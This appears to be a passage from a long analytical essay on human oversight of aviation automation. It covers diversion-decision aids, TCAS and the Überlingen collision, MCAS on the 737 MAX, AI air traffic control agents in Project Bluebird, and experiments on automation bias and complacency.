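Pilots sometimes have to divert, or land somewhere other than the planned destination. In *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed three experienced pilots two mock-ups of a tool for this decision. One put warning icons next to facts about nearby airports, such as a slippery runway. The other ranked the airports by criteria the pilot had entered.

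Overall, the pilots preferred the unobtrusive hints. One had made four or five diversions in twelve years, and doubted that pilots would be open to a tool they used only for diversions. Pilots already check during normal flight where they could land, so hints would fit into work they do every day. The pilots also didn't want to decide during an emergency how far to trust the software. One pilot saw a legal advantage in following a certified tool, because a screenshot could help defend the decision in court. That would give pilots a reason to follow advice they doubted, and traffic managers using SMART may have one too.

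Three interviews were not enough to settle the matter, so Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. Each pilot sat alone at a simulated Airbus A320 with a tablet tool that listed nearby airports and showed them on a map. There were four versions of the tool, each used by a different group of eight pilots. The last column of the table gives the main sign of over-reliance, from a scenario in which Hamburg airport closed.

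| Version | In normal flight | After the emergency began | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No tool | A plain table of airports | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | No tool | A ranked table with up to three airports recommended | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | A table with possible problems highlighted | The same table, with highlights adjusted to the emergency | 4 of 8 |
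| Both | A table with possible problems highlighted | A ranked table with up to three airports recommended | 3 of 8 |

The researchers generated the recommendations with a hand-tuned scoring formula, not machine learning. This was enough for the experiment because pilots could not easily work out why an airport scored well.

In the first scenario, an engine failed soon after take-off from Geneva. The tool favoured Paris Charles de Gaulle, a sensible choice that 30 of the 32 pilots made. Compared with the baseline, pilots decided 85 seconds sooner with recommendations, 99 seconds sooner with continuous support and 119 seconds sooner with both. The differences between the three AI versions could have been due to chance.

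In the second scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea on a flight from Tenerife to Munich. The tool favoured diverting to Casablanca. The researchers expected pilots to resist this, because four pilots in an earlier focus group had preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife. But 31 of 32 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no AI help, so the scenario is a weak test of over-reliance. Pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but this difference is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about six seconds slower to 170 seconds faster. Many of the pilots with both kinds of support had already picked Casablanca in case something urgent happened, and the recommendation confirmed their plan.

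The third scenario was designed to expose over-reliance. A power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before the aircraft was due to land. The tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but many other flights bound for Hamburg would also be diverting there. The tool had no traffic data, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only what was in the table. The pilots' choices differed reliably in this scenario, but their decision times did not.

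When given only recommendations, six of eight pilots chose Hanover without thinking about traffic, compared with one of eight at baseline. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), but its size is very uncertain. The evidence that continuous support reduces the problem is much weaker. Four of eight pilots did the same with continuous support, and if it worked no better than recommendations, a difference at least this large in its favour would still appear by chance about 30% of the time. Pilots made the fewest over-reliant choices with the plain table, which offered no judgement about any airport.

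The tool's red highlights may explain why continuous support did not do better. They marked slightly wet runways at several airports, including Berlin, a good alternative to Hanover. Pilots knew the runways were safe, but many found the red hard to ignore, and some came to favour airports without it. A red mark can therefore work like a small recommendation, even if the designer meant it only as information.

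Three pilots in the recommendations group ignored the ranking and came up with their own options, and two of them thought of the traffic. This fits the argument for forward reasoning, but those two may have been more sceptical or better informed than the others.

The sample and design also limit what the study can show. Thirty of the 32 participants were first officers, their median age was 31, and half had made no more than one diversion. They worked alone, whereas in an airliner a second pilot might have mentioned the queue for Hanover. Everyone did the scenarios in the same order, starting with one in which the tool was right, because the researchers wanted to establish trust.

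In interviews afterwards, 30 pilots said that the tool's main benefit was quick access to so much information in one place, which even the baseline version provided. All accepted the hints in principle. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or suggested adding them, but 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. An airport might therefore get much of the benefit from a good shared display before it adds any AI advice. In the late-departure example, showing everyone that the loader had broken down and was working again might have prevented the mistaken time of 10:15.

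### Time, missed hints and silence

Critics of this view object that weighing evidence takes longer than approving an answer. Zhang and colleagues found that continuous support was no slower than recommendations, because checking a recommendation also takes time. But they started timing only when the pilot opened the tool or switched it to emergency mode, so they did not count the minutes pilots had already spent studying airports. A pilot in cruise can often spare those minutes, but a controller handling a busy runway may not be able to.

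Preparation is also less useful when events take an unexpected turn. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine while the aircraft flew on, so they had to reassess their options. Most had prepared for an urgent landing before Hamburg closed, but after the closure they needed an airport convenient for the destination. In a runway conflict, fifty seconds leaves almost no time to explore options, so support has to come earlier, for example by showing the controller that a taxiing aircraft is approaching its holding point too fast.

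Another objection is that people may ignore help that does not demand attention. The sketchers who never opened the wind map had access to the information they needed, and six of the pilots in the diversion study found the table overwhelming. Supporters can reply that someone who misses a hint is no worse off than someone without the tool, whereas a bad recommendation can lead people to a choice they would not have made alone.

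This reply is sound only if people do not take the absence of a hint as reassurance. Some pilots in the diversion study took the lack of highlights on an airport as confirmation of their choice, which is reliance in the narrow sense. But the tool gave no warning about traffic at Hanover because it had no traffic data. Designers could reduce this risk by listing what the system does not check and reserving intrusive alarms for a few serious dangers.

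Critiquing partly avoids missed hints because the software responds to a plan a person has already made. A handler who enters 10:05 and immediately sees that no tug is available is less likely to overlook this than one who has to find it among twenty columns. But a critic that lacks traffic data will not flag the Hanover plan, and the pilot may take the lack of a warning as approval.

### What "human-AI teaming" means

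Engineers often describe supportive systems as members of a team. *Human Automation Teaming* describes a model in which the system shows the reasoning behind its advice, the person and the system can communicate in both directions, and the person decides what to carry out. Its developers built these features into a tablet that 12 airline pilots used for diversion decisions. In a related study, NASA researchers asked people to follow flights from a ground station with and without teaming features, and participants preferred having them. This preference does not show that people make fewer mistakes with the features.

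HAIKU, a European Union research project that began in 2022, developed prototype assistants for cockpits, control towers and airports. It drew on the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's distinction between cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the machine helps a person reach their own goal under a fixed division of tasks. In collaboration, the two share a goal and can change who does what as the situation develops. The project also informed Barry Kirwan's human factors requirements, which a later section covers.

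HAIKU's airport case, at London Luton, uses AI to look for patterns in safety data so that staff can decide what to change. Staff have time to investigate a pattern before acting on it. HAIKU's tower case also comes under the heading of teaming, but its assistant recommends the order in which arrivals and departures use a runway. It therefore belongs with the systems in the previous section, unless controllers form their own sequence first.

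A sceptic would say that neither is a teammate. A human colleague can notice that someone is struggling, feel responsible for an error and answer for it afterwards. Calling software a teammate may lead people to expect the same of it and to trust it too much. Defenders of the term can reply that it describes how people and software exchange information and divide tasks, not the software's moral status. That is reasonable, but designers could build and test the same features without using the term.

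One of these features is the ability to question the machine's answer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, pilots could edit the criteria behind the recommendations, and some did so when the tool left out an airport they favoured. Several relaxed a criterion they thought unimportant, saw their airport move up and took this as confirmation. Editing the criteria can be a useful check, but it can also be a way of adjusting the tool until it recommends what the pilot already wanted. One pilot could not get the tool to recommend his choice whatever he changed, which made him reconsider his decision.

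## The view that machines should act alone when seconds count

Approving a recommendation and reasoning with support both take time. A slow answer about a SMART reroute usually loses only minutes. But when a machine detects a collision 35 seconds away, each second it waits for someone to approve an escape manoeuvre leaves less time for the manoeuvre to work.

Supporters of a third view would therefore remove the approval step from some decisions. Suppose an automatic manoeuvre is right 999 times in 1,000, and waiting for approval makes one in fifty of the right ones come too late. Out of 1,000 manoeuvres, the approval step then spoils about 20 good ones and stops at most one bad one. It may not stop even that one, because a person with a few seconds has little chance of finding the machine's error. A later section covers how much time people need for this.

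Supporters can argue that people should make these decisions in advance, without believing that machines have better judgement. Unlike a controller with fifty seconds to decide, engineers, pilots and regulators can spend years agreeing which action should follow which measurements, and can test the rule in thousands of simulated encounters.

### How TCAS works

The collision avoidance system TCAS is aviation's best-known example of a decision made in advance. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident investigation bureau's account of a collision in 2002, describes how it works:

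1. The system sends out a radio query, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. The delay gives the distance, a directional antenna gives the bearing, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude.
2. Every second, the computer recalculates the time until the two aircraft are closest. This is roughly their distance divided by their closing speed.
3. Above 20,000 feet, when that time falls below 48 seconds, the crew hears "traffic, traffic". This traffic advisory tells them to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre.
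4. Below 35 seconds, if the aircraft would pass too close vertically, the crew receives a resolution advisory. The two aircraft's computers coordinate by radio so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend, normally at 1,500 feet a minute.

Two aircraft closing at 710 knots are about seven nautical miles apart 35 seconds before they meet. If both crews respond to their advisories after five seconds, each aircraft climbs or descends about 750 feet in the remaining 30 seconds, ignoring the time it takes to reach the required rate, which puts them 1,500 feet apart vertically. A crew that spends another 15 seconds checking with the controller climbs or descends only 375 feet. If one crew does the opposite of its advisory, it can cancel the vertical separation the other aircraft gains.

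Pilots now have to follow TCAS over a controller's instruction because the system coordinates the advisories it gives two aircraft, and the controller usually can't see either one. The German report concludes that checking with the controller after an advisory would defeat the purpose of the system. American guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation warns that a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". Pilots may still refuse an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, for example by causing a stall.

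On the ten-level scale, TCAS is only at level 4, because it suggests one action and a pilot flies it. But the pilot's task is to carry out the advisory without judging it. The BFU, as quoted by FlightGlobal, called TCAS "a semi-automatic system".

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard. A Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles. The control centre in Zurich was responsible for the two aircraft.

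Two controllers were on duty in Zurich, but one had gone to rest at about 21:15 UTC, a practice managers had tolerated on quiet nights for years. The remaining controller covered two workstations with different radio frequencies and radar displays at different scales. A delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen airport took most of the controller's attention in the last five minutes. The controller needed to phone Friedrichshafen about it but could not get through because technicians had disconnected the main lines and the backup line was faulty.

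The technicians were also working on the radar system, which was running in a reduced mode. The minimum distance between aircraft had gone up from five to seven nautical miles, and the visual part of the conflict alert was missing. Nothing on the screen indicated this, and the controller did not know. The two assistants on the shift had no authority to control traffic. A manager and another controller were present because of the maintenance, but the controller on duty did not know what they were there to do.

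A working conflict alert in Karlsruhe, the neighbouring centre, went off two minutes and eight seconds before the collision. The controller there tried eleven times to telephone Zurich, the responsible centre, but could not get through. The controller could have broadcast on the emergency frequency, but Karlsruhe's rules required coordination with the responsible centre before acting outside its own area.

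At 21:34:42, fifty seconds before the collision, both crews heard "traffic, traffic". Seven seconds later the Zurich controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend quickly. Its crew was just starting to descend when, at 21:34:56, TCAS issued resolution advisories for the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb.

The Boeing's captain, alone at the controls while the copilot was in the lavatory, followed his TCAS instruction within about two seconds. In the Tupolev, an extra pilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb. The instructor in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The extra pilot asked, "descend?" At 21:35:03 the controller repeated his instruction to descend and reported traffic at two o'clock, to the right, although the Boeing was on the left.

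The audible conflict alert sounded in Zurich at 21:35:00, but nobody in the control room noticed it. The controller saw the Tupolev descending, assumed the problem was under control and turned back to the Airbus, whose crew had already called twice. The Boeing's crew reported their "TCAS descent" 13 seconds before the collision, but other transmissions partly covered the message. Eight seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's TCAS issued an instruction to climb faster. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

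The Boeing had descended 1,110 feet by then. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the two would probably have missed each other by about that distance. The controller's instruction could also have worked if it had come earlier or if the Boeing had stayed level, but combining it with the Boeing's descent led to the disaster.

The rules were unclear about whether the crew should follow TCAS or the controller. One ICAO document required pilots to avoid manoeuvring against a TCAS advisory. Another described TCAS as an aid whose procedures should not stop pilots from using their "best judgement and full authority". The Tupolev operator's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the international rules differently. The Tupolev's crew had studied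 TCAS but not practised with it, because their simulators lacked it.

The BFU named the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the advisory as the immediate causes. It also blamed the contradictory rules and the Zurich company's management. The Überlingen collision, which supporters of automatic action often cite, is stronger evidence for having one clear authority than for trusting machines. The Boeing's pilots followed their advisory but died because the Tupolev's crew did not follow theirs.

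### What changed afterwards

Three months after the collision, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow resolution advisories even when a controller instructs otherwise. ICAO amended its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now never manoeuvre against an advisory, and controllers must not try to change an aircraft's flight path once its crew has reported one. Even so, in a later near-collision that Swiss investigators examined, one crew followed its advisories only at first and then went back to the controller's instructions. The aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

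Engineers also changed the software. The version on both aircraft could reverse an advisory if circumstances changed, but it did not do so at Überlingen. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), a correction followed in 2004, after European researchers found weaknesses when one aircraft did not follow its advisory. Version 7.1 included the correction and, as the FAA's introduction to it explains, replaced the vague "adjust vertical speed" with "level off". ICAO's deadline for upgrading existing aircraft was January 2017, according to FAA slides. Correcting a known weakness in a system with one narrow task therefore took more than twelve years.

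Airbus went further and let the autopilot fly the advisory, first on the A380 in 2009. If the autopilot is on, it climbs or descends while the pilots monitor it and can disconnect it. This removes hesitation and overreaction, but it might not have prevented the Überlingen collision. The Tupolev's crew switched off the autopilot's pitch control in the same second that the advisory arrived, because they were already obeying the controller.

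The BFU also recommended sending advisories automatically to controllers' screens. Some control centres now display them, but no worldwide rule requires it. The information could stop a controller from contradicting TCAS, but only if it arrives quickly. In Zurich, the controller repeated the order to descend seven seconds after the advisory. Critics worry that a controller who sees an advisory may be tempted to intervene when the safest course is to say nothing.

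### Automatic pull-ups in fighter aircraft

A fighter pilot who loses consciousness in a hard turn cannot respond to a warning. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system in 2014. It continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft must start pulling up within a second or two to clear the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it.

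In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn and the aircraft dived. The instructor, flying nearby, was still shouting at the student to recover when the aircraft's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive. By mid-2019 the Air Force credited the system with saving eight pilots in seven incidents.

Seven incidents are few, but what would have happened without the system is much clearer than with SMART's reroutes. An unconscious pilot diving towards the ground would almost certainly have died. But the count provides little information about unwanted pull-ups, which matter because pilots switch off systems that interrupt them. The engineers therefore made the system wait until nearly the last moment, by which time a conscious pilot would normally have acted.

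Similar reasoning underlies Garmin Autoland, which lands a light aircraft if it determines that the pilot cannot. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this "celebrated automation" with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes damaged confidence in the technology and in the organisations responsible for it.

### The 737 MAX accidents

Boeing's MCAS software adjusted the horizontal tail to push the 737 MAX's nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. The original version took that angle from one sensor, although the aircraft had two. If the sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. The pilots could counter it with a switch on the control column, but about five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS could push the nose down again.

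On 29 October 2018, a wrongly calibrated sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610. The crew countered it more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. The day before, another crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the electric trim, with a third pilot in the cockpit to help.

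After that accident, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots to use the cut-out switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them on 10 March 2019, but at high speed they could not move the tail with the manual wheel. The electric trim came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died.

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted push and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the company's simulator tests had not included the other alarms the same sensor failure would set off. The real crews had to diagnose the fault while the control column shook and their airspeed and altitude displays disagreed.

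Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle acceptably in rare conditions, not because pilots had too little time to act, so the argument for automatic action when seconds count never applied to it. When its sensor failed, MCAS created an emergency that did leave pilots too little time. Boeing's corrected version compares both sensors, acts only once for each event, and cannot push the nose down harder than a pilot can counter by pulling back on the controls.

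A person ready to take over is not enough protection. In the flight tests that Wang and colleagues reviewed, the safety pilot kept a hand over the autopilot's disengage switch during take-off. That helps if one press restores normal flight, but the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 found the right switches and still could not recover.

### Which decisions suit automatic action

The case for automatic action is most convincing when the task is narrow, engineers have tested the sensor and the ways it fails, a false alarm has a safe result, and everyone knows whose instruction takes priority. The table compares four systems against these conditions.

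| System | Task | Sensor | If the system is wrong or silent | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Separate two aircraft vertically | Radio replies from the other aircraft | When silent, the controller's clearance stands | The advisory outranks the controller |
| F-16 ground avoidance | Miss the ground | Navigation data and a terrain map | A false alarm causes a brief climb | The pilot can override |
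| Original MCAS | Push the nose down at steep angles | One sensor with no cross-check | A false reading causes repeated dives | Pilot and software counteract each other |
| Learned departure sequencer | Divide delay among many flights | Cameras, schedules and times people enter | Aircraft can wait at their stands | Several organisations share it |

A learned sequencer has a good safe default, since an aircraft at its stand with its engines off is in little danger. It meets the other conditions less well. Its data can omit important facts, such as the repaired loader in the late-departure example, and no sensor can measure whether it is fair to help one airline at another's expense. Above all, the people involved had half an hour, so urgency was no reason to exclude them.

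The parties could still agree on some decisions in advance. For instance, they might let the software move any start-up time by up to five minutes without asking, but require a person to approve larger moves or a second delay to the same flight. This would suit a system that makes hundreds of small changes a day. A learned model would still be harder to check than TCAS because its response to new traffic does not follow from a short list of rules. Engineers would also have to retest it after each retraining.

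Runway status lights meet the conditions better. At about twenty US airports, lights in the pavement turn red automatically when surveillance data indicate that a runway is unsafe to enter or to take off from. Pilots must stop at red even if a controller has cleared them, and the absence of red never gives permission to go. But systems with such narrow tasks leave gaps. TCAS withholds resolution advisories close to the ground. Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* reports that after the 2025 Washington collision, investigators recommended collision avoidance systems for new and existing aircraft.

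### Experiments with AI controlling a sector

Controlling a whole sector of airspace is a much broader task, and Britain's Project Bluebird is developing AI agents to do it. The project is a partnership between the air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The agents practise in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of British airspace built from flight records. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) explains that qualified controllers can watch a run, question the agent and intervene.

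In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave two AI agents the practical exams from NATS's basic course, which trainees take after about five months. Each agent controlled a fictional sector for three half-hour runs. Instructors marked safety, controlling, planning and coordination, but not radio communication. To check the marking, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs by trainees and agents. They agreed fairly well (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and at least as well on the agents' runs as on the trainees'.

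In the January 2025 exam, Falcon, an agent that searches for efficient routes, was satisfactory only in coordination. Hawk, which follows rules drawn from interviews with controllers, was unsatisfactory in all four areas. NATS's research lead said in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI* that one agent had to plan less far ahead to keep up with the exam, and that this weakened its long-term planning. After the developers revised Hawk to identify conflicts earlier, it was satisfactory in every area except safety in August 2025, but it failed again because candidates must pass all four.

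The assessors objected that separation was not always "ensured", though neither agent failed on safety for letting aircraft get too close. Hawk's assessors counted six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance. Separation is ensured when aircraft would stay apart even if no further instruction reached them, as when a controller has already given them safe levels. The agents sometimes relied on being able to give another instruction later, so they lacked the safe default that makes automatic action defensible.

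The clean separation record is weak evidence, because an agent that lost separation at random twice an hour on average would still have a 5% chance of getting through 90 minutes without a loss. The better agent was also a set of hand-written rules, so its improvement may not carry over to learned systems. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an agent that Bluebird trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error in simulation. But Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, argue that such agents are difficult to verify and explain, and that they often issue streams of tiny corrections that no pilot could follow by radio.

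Kent and colleagues propose an agent called Mallard that simulates each plan before giving any instruction, testing it against different winds, slow pilots and 15 minutes without radio contact. This directly addresses the assessors' complaint. To make the task manageable, they confine aircraft to fixed lanes, so the agent chooses among a few lanes and levels instead of every possible heading. Mallard has resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios but has not yet taken the full assessment.

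The project's next major step is a shadow trial, in which an agent receives live traffic data but sends instructions only to simulated aircraft. Karp and Iannotta reported in Aerospace America that the researchers planned it for 2026 and would compare the agent with the controllers on duty. In January 2026, Keane, Pepper and colleagues still listed the trial as an aim in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* and did not yet claim that the digital twin was accurate enough for its intended uses. In March, NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026) described the work as exploring how AI could support controllers. The twin's first live use, according to NATS (2026), was to assess human trainees.

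EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, which controls upper airspace over part of north-western Europe, has a narrower plan. According to the *ARGOS Factsheet*, its future system, ARGOS, will propose solutions to controllers and could carry them out itself in some conditions, such as night traffic. In the centre's presentation *ARGOS*, the system would fully automate separation in basic traffic and support people in complex traffic. The system requires aircraft to be at least five nautical miles apart now and eight miles apart in the forecast for eight minutes ahead. Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that ARGOS was still a prototype and used hand-written methods instead of machine learning.

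Zurich was controlling three aircraft on the night of the Überlingen collision, the sort of traffic Maastricht wants to automate. Karlsruhe's alert detected the conflict more than two minutes before the collision, so software with authority to act could probably have separated the aircraft before TCAS was needed. But Zurich's radar was running in a reduced mode that night, and the controller did not know which functions were missing. An automatic controller would need a reliable way to detect such a fault, and someone awake to take over.

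## Can people catch a machine's mistake in the time they have?

The three views differ first on whether people can correct the machine in time. The calculations supporting human approval assumed reviewers catch 60% of bad recommendations, but the true share depends partly on how long a correction takes.

### The time budget

To correct a mistake, a person has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a response and tell whoever will carry it out. That person then has to act. The correction succeeds only if

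detection + diagnosis + decision + communication + action < time remaining

Suppose a truck drives onto a runway when an arriving jet is 50 seconds away, and an AI system monitoring the runway fails to recognise the truck. (The durations are illustrative.) The controller needs 5 seconds to see that the truck is not leaving, 2 to decide and 5 to tell the crew to break off the landing. The crew and the aircraft need another 10 to stop the descent and start climbing. These steps take 22 seconds, which leaves the controller 28 seconds to notice the truck.

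| Step | Controller looks every 20 seconds | Controller looks every 40 seconds | A working alert sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, at worst | 20 s | 40 s | 2 s |
| Diagnosis | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Decision | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Communication | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Action | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Total | 42 s | 62 s | 24 s |
| Left over from 50 s | 8 s | 12 s too late | 26 s |

A controller who looks at that part of the runway every 20 seconds always sees the truck in time. But if the system has worked well for months, the controller may have got used to looking only every 40 seconds. The truck can enter at any moment between two looks, so the controller sees it in time in only 28 cases out of 40, or 70%. The controller is as skilled as before and reacts just as quickly after seeing the truck, so the whole delay comes from noticing it later.

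The system could also make the opposite mistake and warn of a truck that is not there. The controller would have 26 seconds to look out of the window, but little reason to do so before acting. A needless go-around uses some fuel and a few minutes, whereas overruling a correct warning could kill people. It is therefore better to follow the warning immediately and investigate afterwards, as pilots do with TCAS.

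A reroute allows much more time, but a queue of proposals can use it up. Suppose software proposes a path through a storm gap for a flight that leaves in 30 minutes. A specialist needs two minutes to compare the proposal with the newest radar picture, four to find out why they differ and one to decide. Sending out a different route takes five minutes, and the airline and crew need eight more to check the fuel and load the route. That takes 20 minutes in total, leaving ten to spare. If five proposals arrive together, though, the specialist must finish all of them by the 17th minute to leave time for the last two steps. At seven minutes each, only the first two get a full check.

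*Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017) tested a rerouting decision under this kind of pressure. Sixteen volunteers at the FAA's technical centre, none with experience of traffic management, had four minutes to move five flights off a route that weather had closed, or 48 seconds per flight. Each flight had six alternative routes, and the volunteers could ask to see the weather, congestion and delay on any of them. Each request took three seconds, so checking all six routes for all five flights would have meant waiting for 90 of the 240 seconds.

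The volunteers also had to report overcrowded sectors and handle messages. They had to respond to these side tasks every 12 seconds on average in the busy condition and every 30 seconds in the quiet one. In most runs, a tool recommended either one route or three. The good version of the tool included the best route for four of the five flights, while the poor version never included it.

When the volunteers had little else to do, the poor version of the tool hardly lowered their scores, because they had time to look for a better route. When they were busy, it lowered their scores much more. Half of them had learned beforehand when the tool was likely to be wrong, which helped only when workload was high. The volunteers were novices and the scoring was artificial, but the pattern is a problem for any plan that relies on people to approve recommendations. Traffic managers need such a tool most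 on busy days with bad weather, when they have the least time to check it.

Designers can give people more time to catch a mistake by warning them earlier. *Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information* (Humm and Abate, 2022) describes three kinds of tool for predicting conflicts between aircraft. Short-term alerts cover the next one to two minutes, tools for checking a controller's current clearances cover up to five to eight minutes, and planning tools cover up to 20 or 30. But longer forecasts are more likely to be wrong, because pilots have more chances to turn, level off or change speed. Even short-term alerts can be wrong, because some only extend each aircraft's path in a straight line and may warn of a conflict when one aircraft is about to level off safely below another.

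Humm and Abate worked on SafeOPS, a European project to develop an AI system that predicts when a crew is about to break off a landing, so that the tower controller can prepare. Existing alerts calculate what will happen if nobody changes course. The SafeOPS tool would instead estimate the probability that the crew will break off the landing, and Humm and Abate ask how a controller should interpret 80% on a display compared with 85% or 99%. Working that out would use some of the seconds gained from the early warning.

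### Having time to look does not mean looking

The pilots who chose the poor route to San Antonio, and those who chose Hanover without thinking of the traffic, had minutes in which they could have found the problem. Experiments on monitoring suggest why people may miss a machine's failures even when they have enough time to catch them.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, asked 40 people to fly a simple simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

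After about 20 minutes, people with a constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the switching routine. The switching routine performed no better on average than the two constant ones combined, so average performance does not explain the difference. The changes in performance probably gave people a reason to keep checking. This result is awkward for designers, who normally try to make a system perform consistently and could hardly justify making it worse every ten minutes to keep people alert.

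When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the routine's reliability varied. They could spot the failures, but steering and fuel management drew their attention away when they had to do those tasks too. In newer work on AI, the instructors who found faults in Project Bluebird's agents had no aircraft of their own to control. A controller who supervised an agent while working other traffic would be closer to the participants who also had to steer and manage fuel.

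*Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025) studied an arrangement that divides flights between a controller and automation. If the controller remains responsible for the automated flights too, monitoring them becomes a side task. Relieving the controller of that responsibility would avoid this, but someone or something else would then have to catch the automation's errors.

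### Errors of omission and commission

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias, which Linda Skitka describes in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, reported waypoints on a map and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said that the other instruments, which they could check it against, were always accurate.

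The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. On average, people who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six (41%), while people without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided group's misses were errors of omission, in which people fail to notice a problem because the machine has not pointed it out. A gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds, which was evidently long enough for people who were watching it to notice.

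In another six events, the aid gave a wrong instruction. Participants followed it 65% of the time, or 3.92 times out of six on average, although the accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it. Following a machine's wrong instruction is called an error of commission. Nearly a quarter of the participants followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

Participants depended on the aid too much even though they trusted it less than its accuracy warranted. On average, they estimated that it announced about 81% of events and gave the right instruction about 82% of the time, when the true figure for both was 94%. A survey of their trust would therefore have given a misleading picture of their behavior.

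Yet participants with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about six on the 12 that it got wrong. If people behaved the same way at other failure rates, the aid would stop increasing correct responses once it failed on about one event in five. The aid did not improve participants' steering, and they found the work as difficult as the other group did.

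The students noticed 59% of the events the aid failed to announce, which is close to the assumed catch rate of 60%, but they resisted only 35% of its wrong instructions. Approving recommendations is more like the second task. In the example with 50 wrong recommendations out of 1,000, a reviewer who stopped 35% of them and refused 2% of the good ones would end up with about 52 mistakes, including the good recommendations refused, compared with 50 if nobody checked.

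People can follow a wrong instruction for several reasons. They may not look at the other instruments. They may look, see the contradiction and decide that the machine is probably right, or they may look at the correct gauge without taking in what it shows. Extra time helps mainly in the first case, and only if people use it to look.

### Do trained controllers do better?

Students taking part for course credit are poor stand-ins for air traffic controllers, who know what a conflict looks like, have practised for years and understand that lives depend on them. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, therefore tested experienced, fully qualified controllers. The controllers worked simulated traffic under Free Flight, a concept in which pilots share responsibility for choosing their routes, and used an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft.

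When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload than without it. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it. They had the skill to find the conflict, but the aid made them less likely to use that skill. The result shows that this can happen to experienced professionals, but because it concerns one particular conflict, it is weak evidence of how often it would happen in the varied traffic of a normal shift.

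Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) reported a similar pattern in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)*. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than by hand, but their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect. They felt more confident about working without the imperfect aid than without the reliable one, so they had noticed its faults, but as with the students, noticing the faults was not enough to make up for them.

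Imperfect advice can still be better than none. Woroch and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment by Trapsilawati and others on software that suggested how to resolve conflicts. Participants did better with even the unreliable version, which resolved the conflict without creating a new one 80% of the time, than with no software. This result is compatible with Metzger and Parasuraman's, because an aid can raise average performance while making people worse in the cases where it fails.

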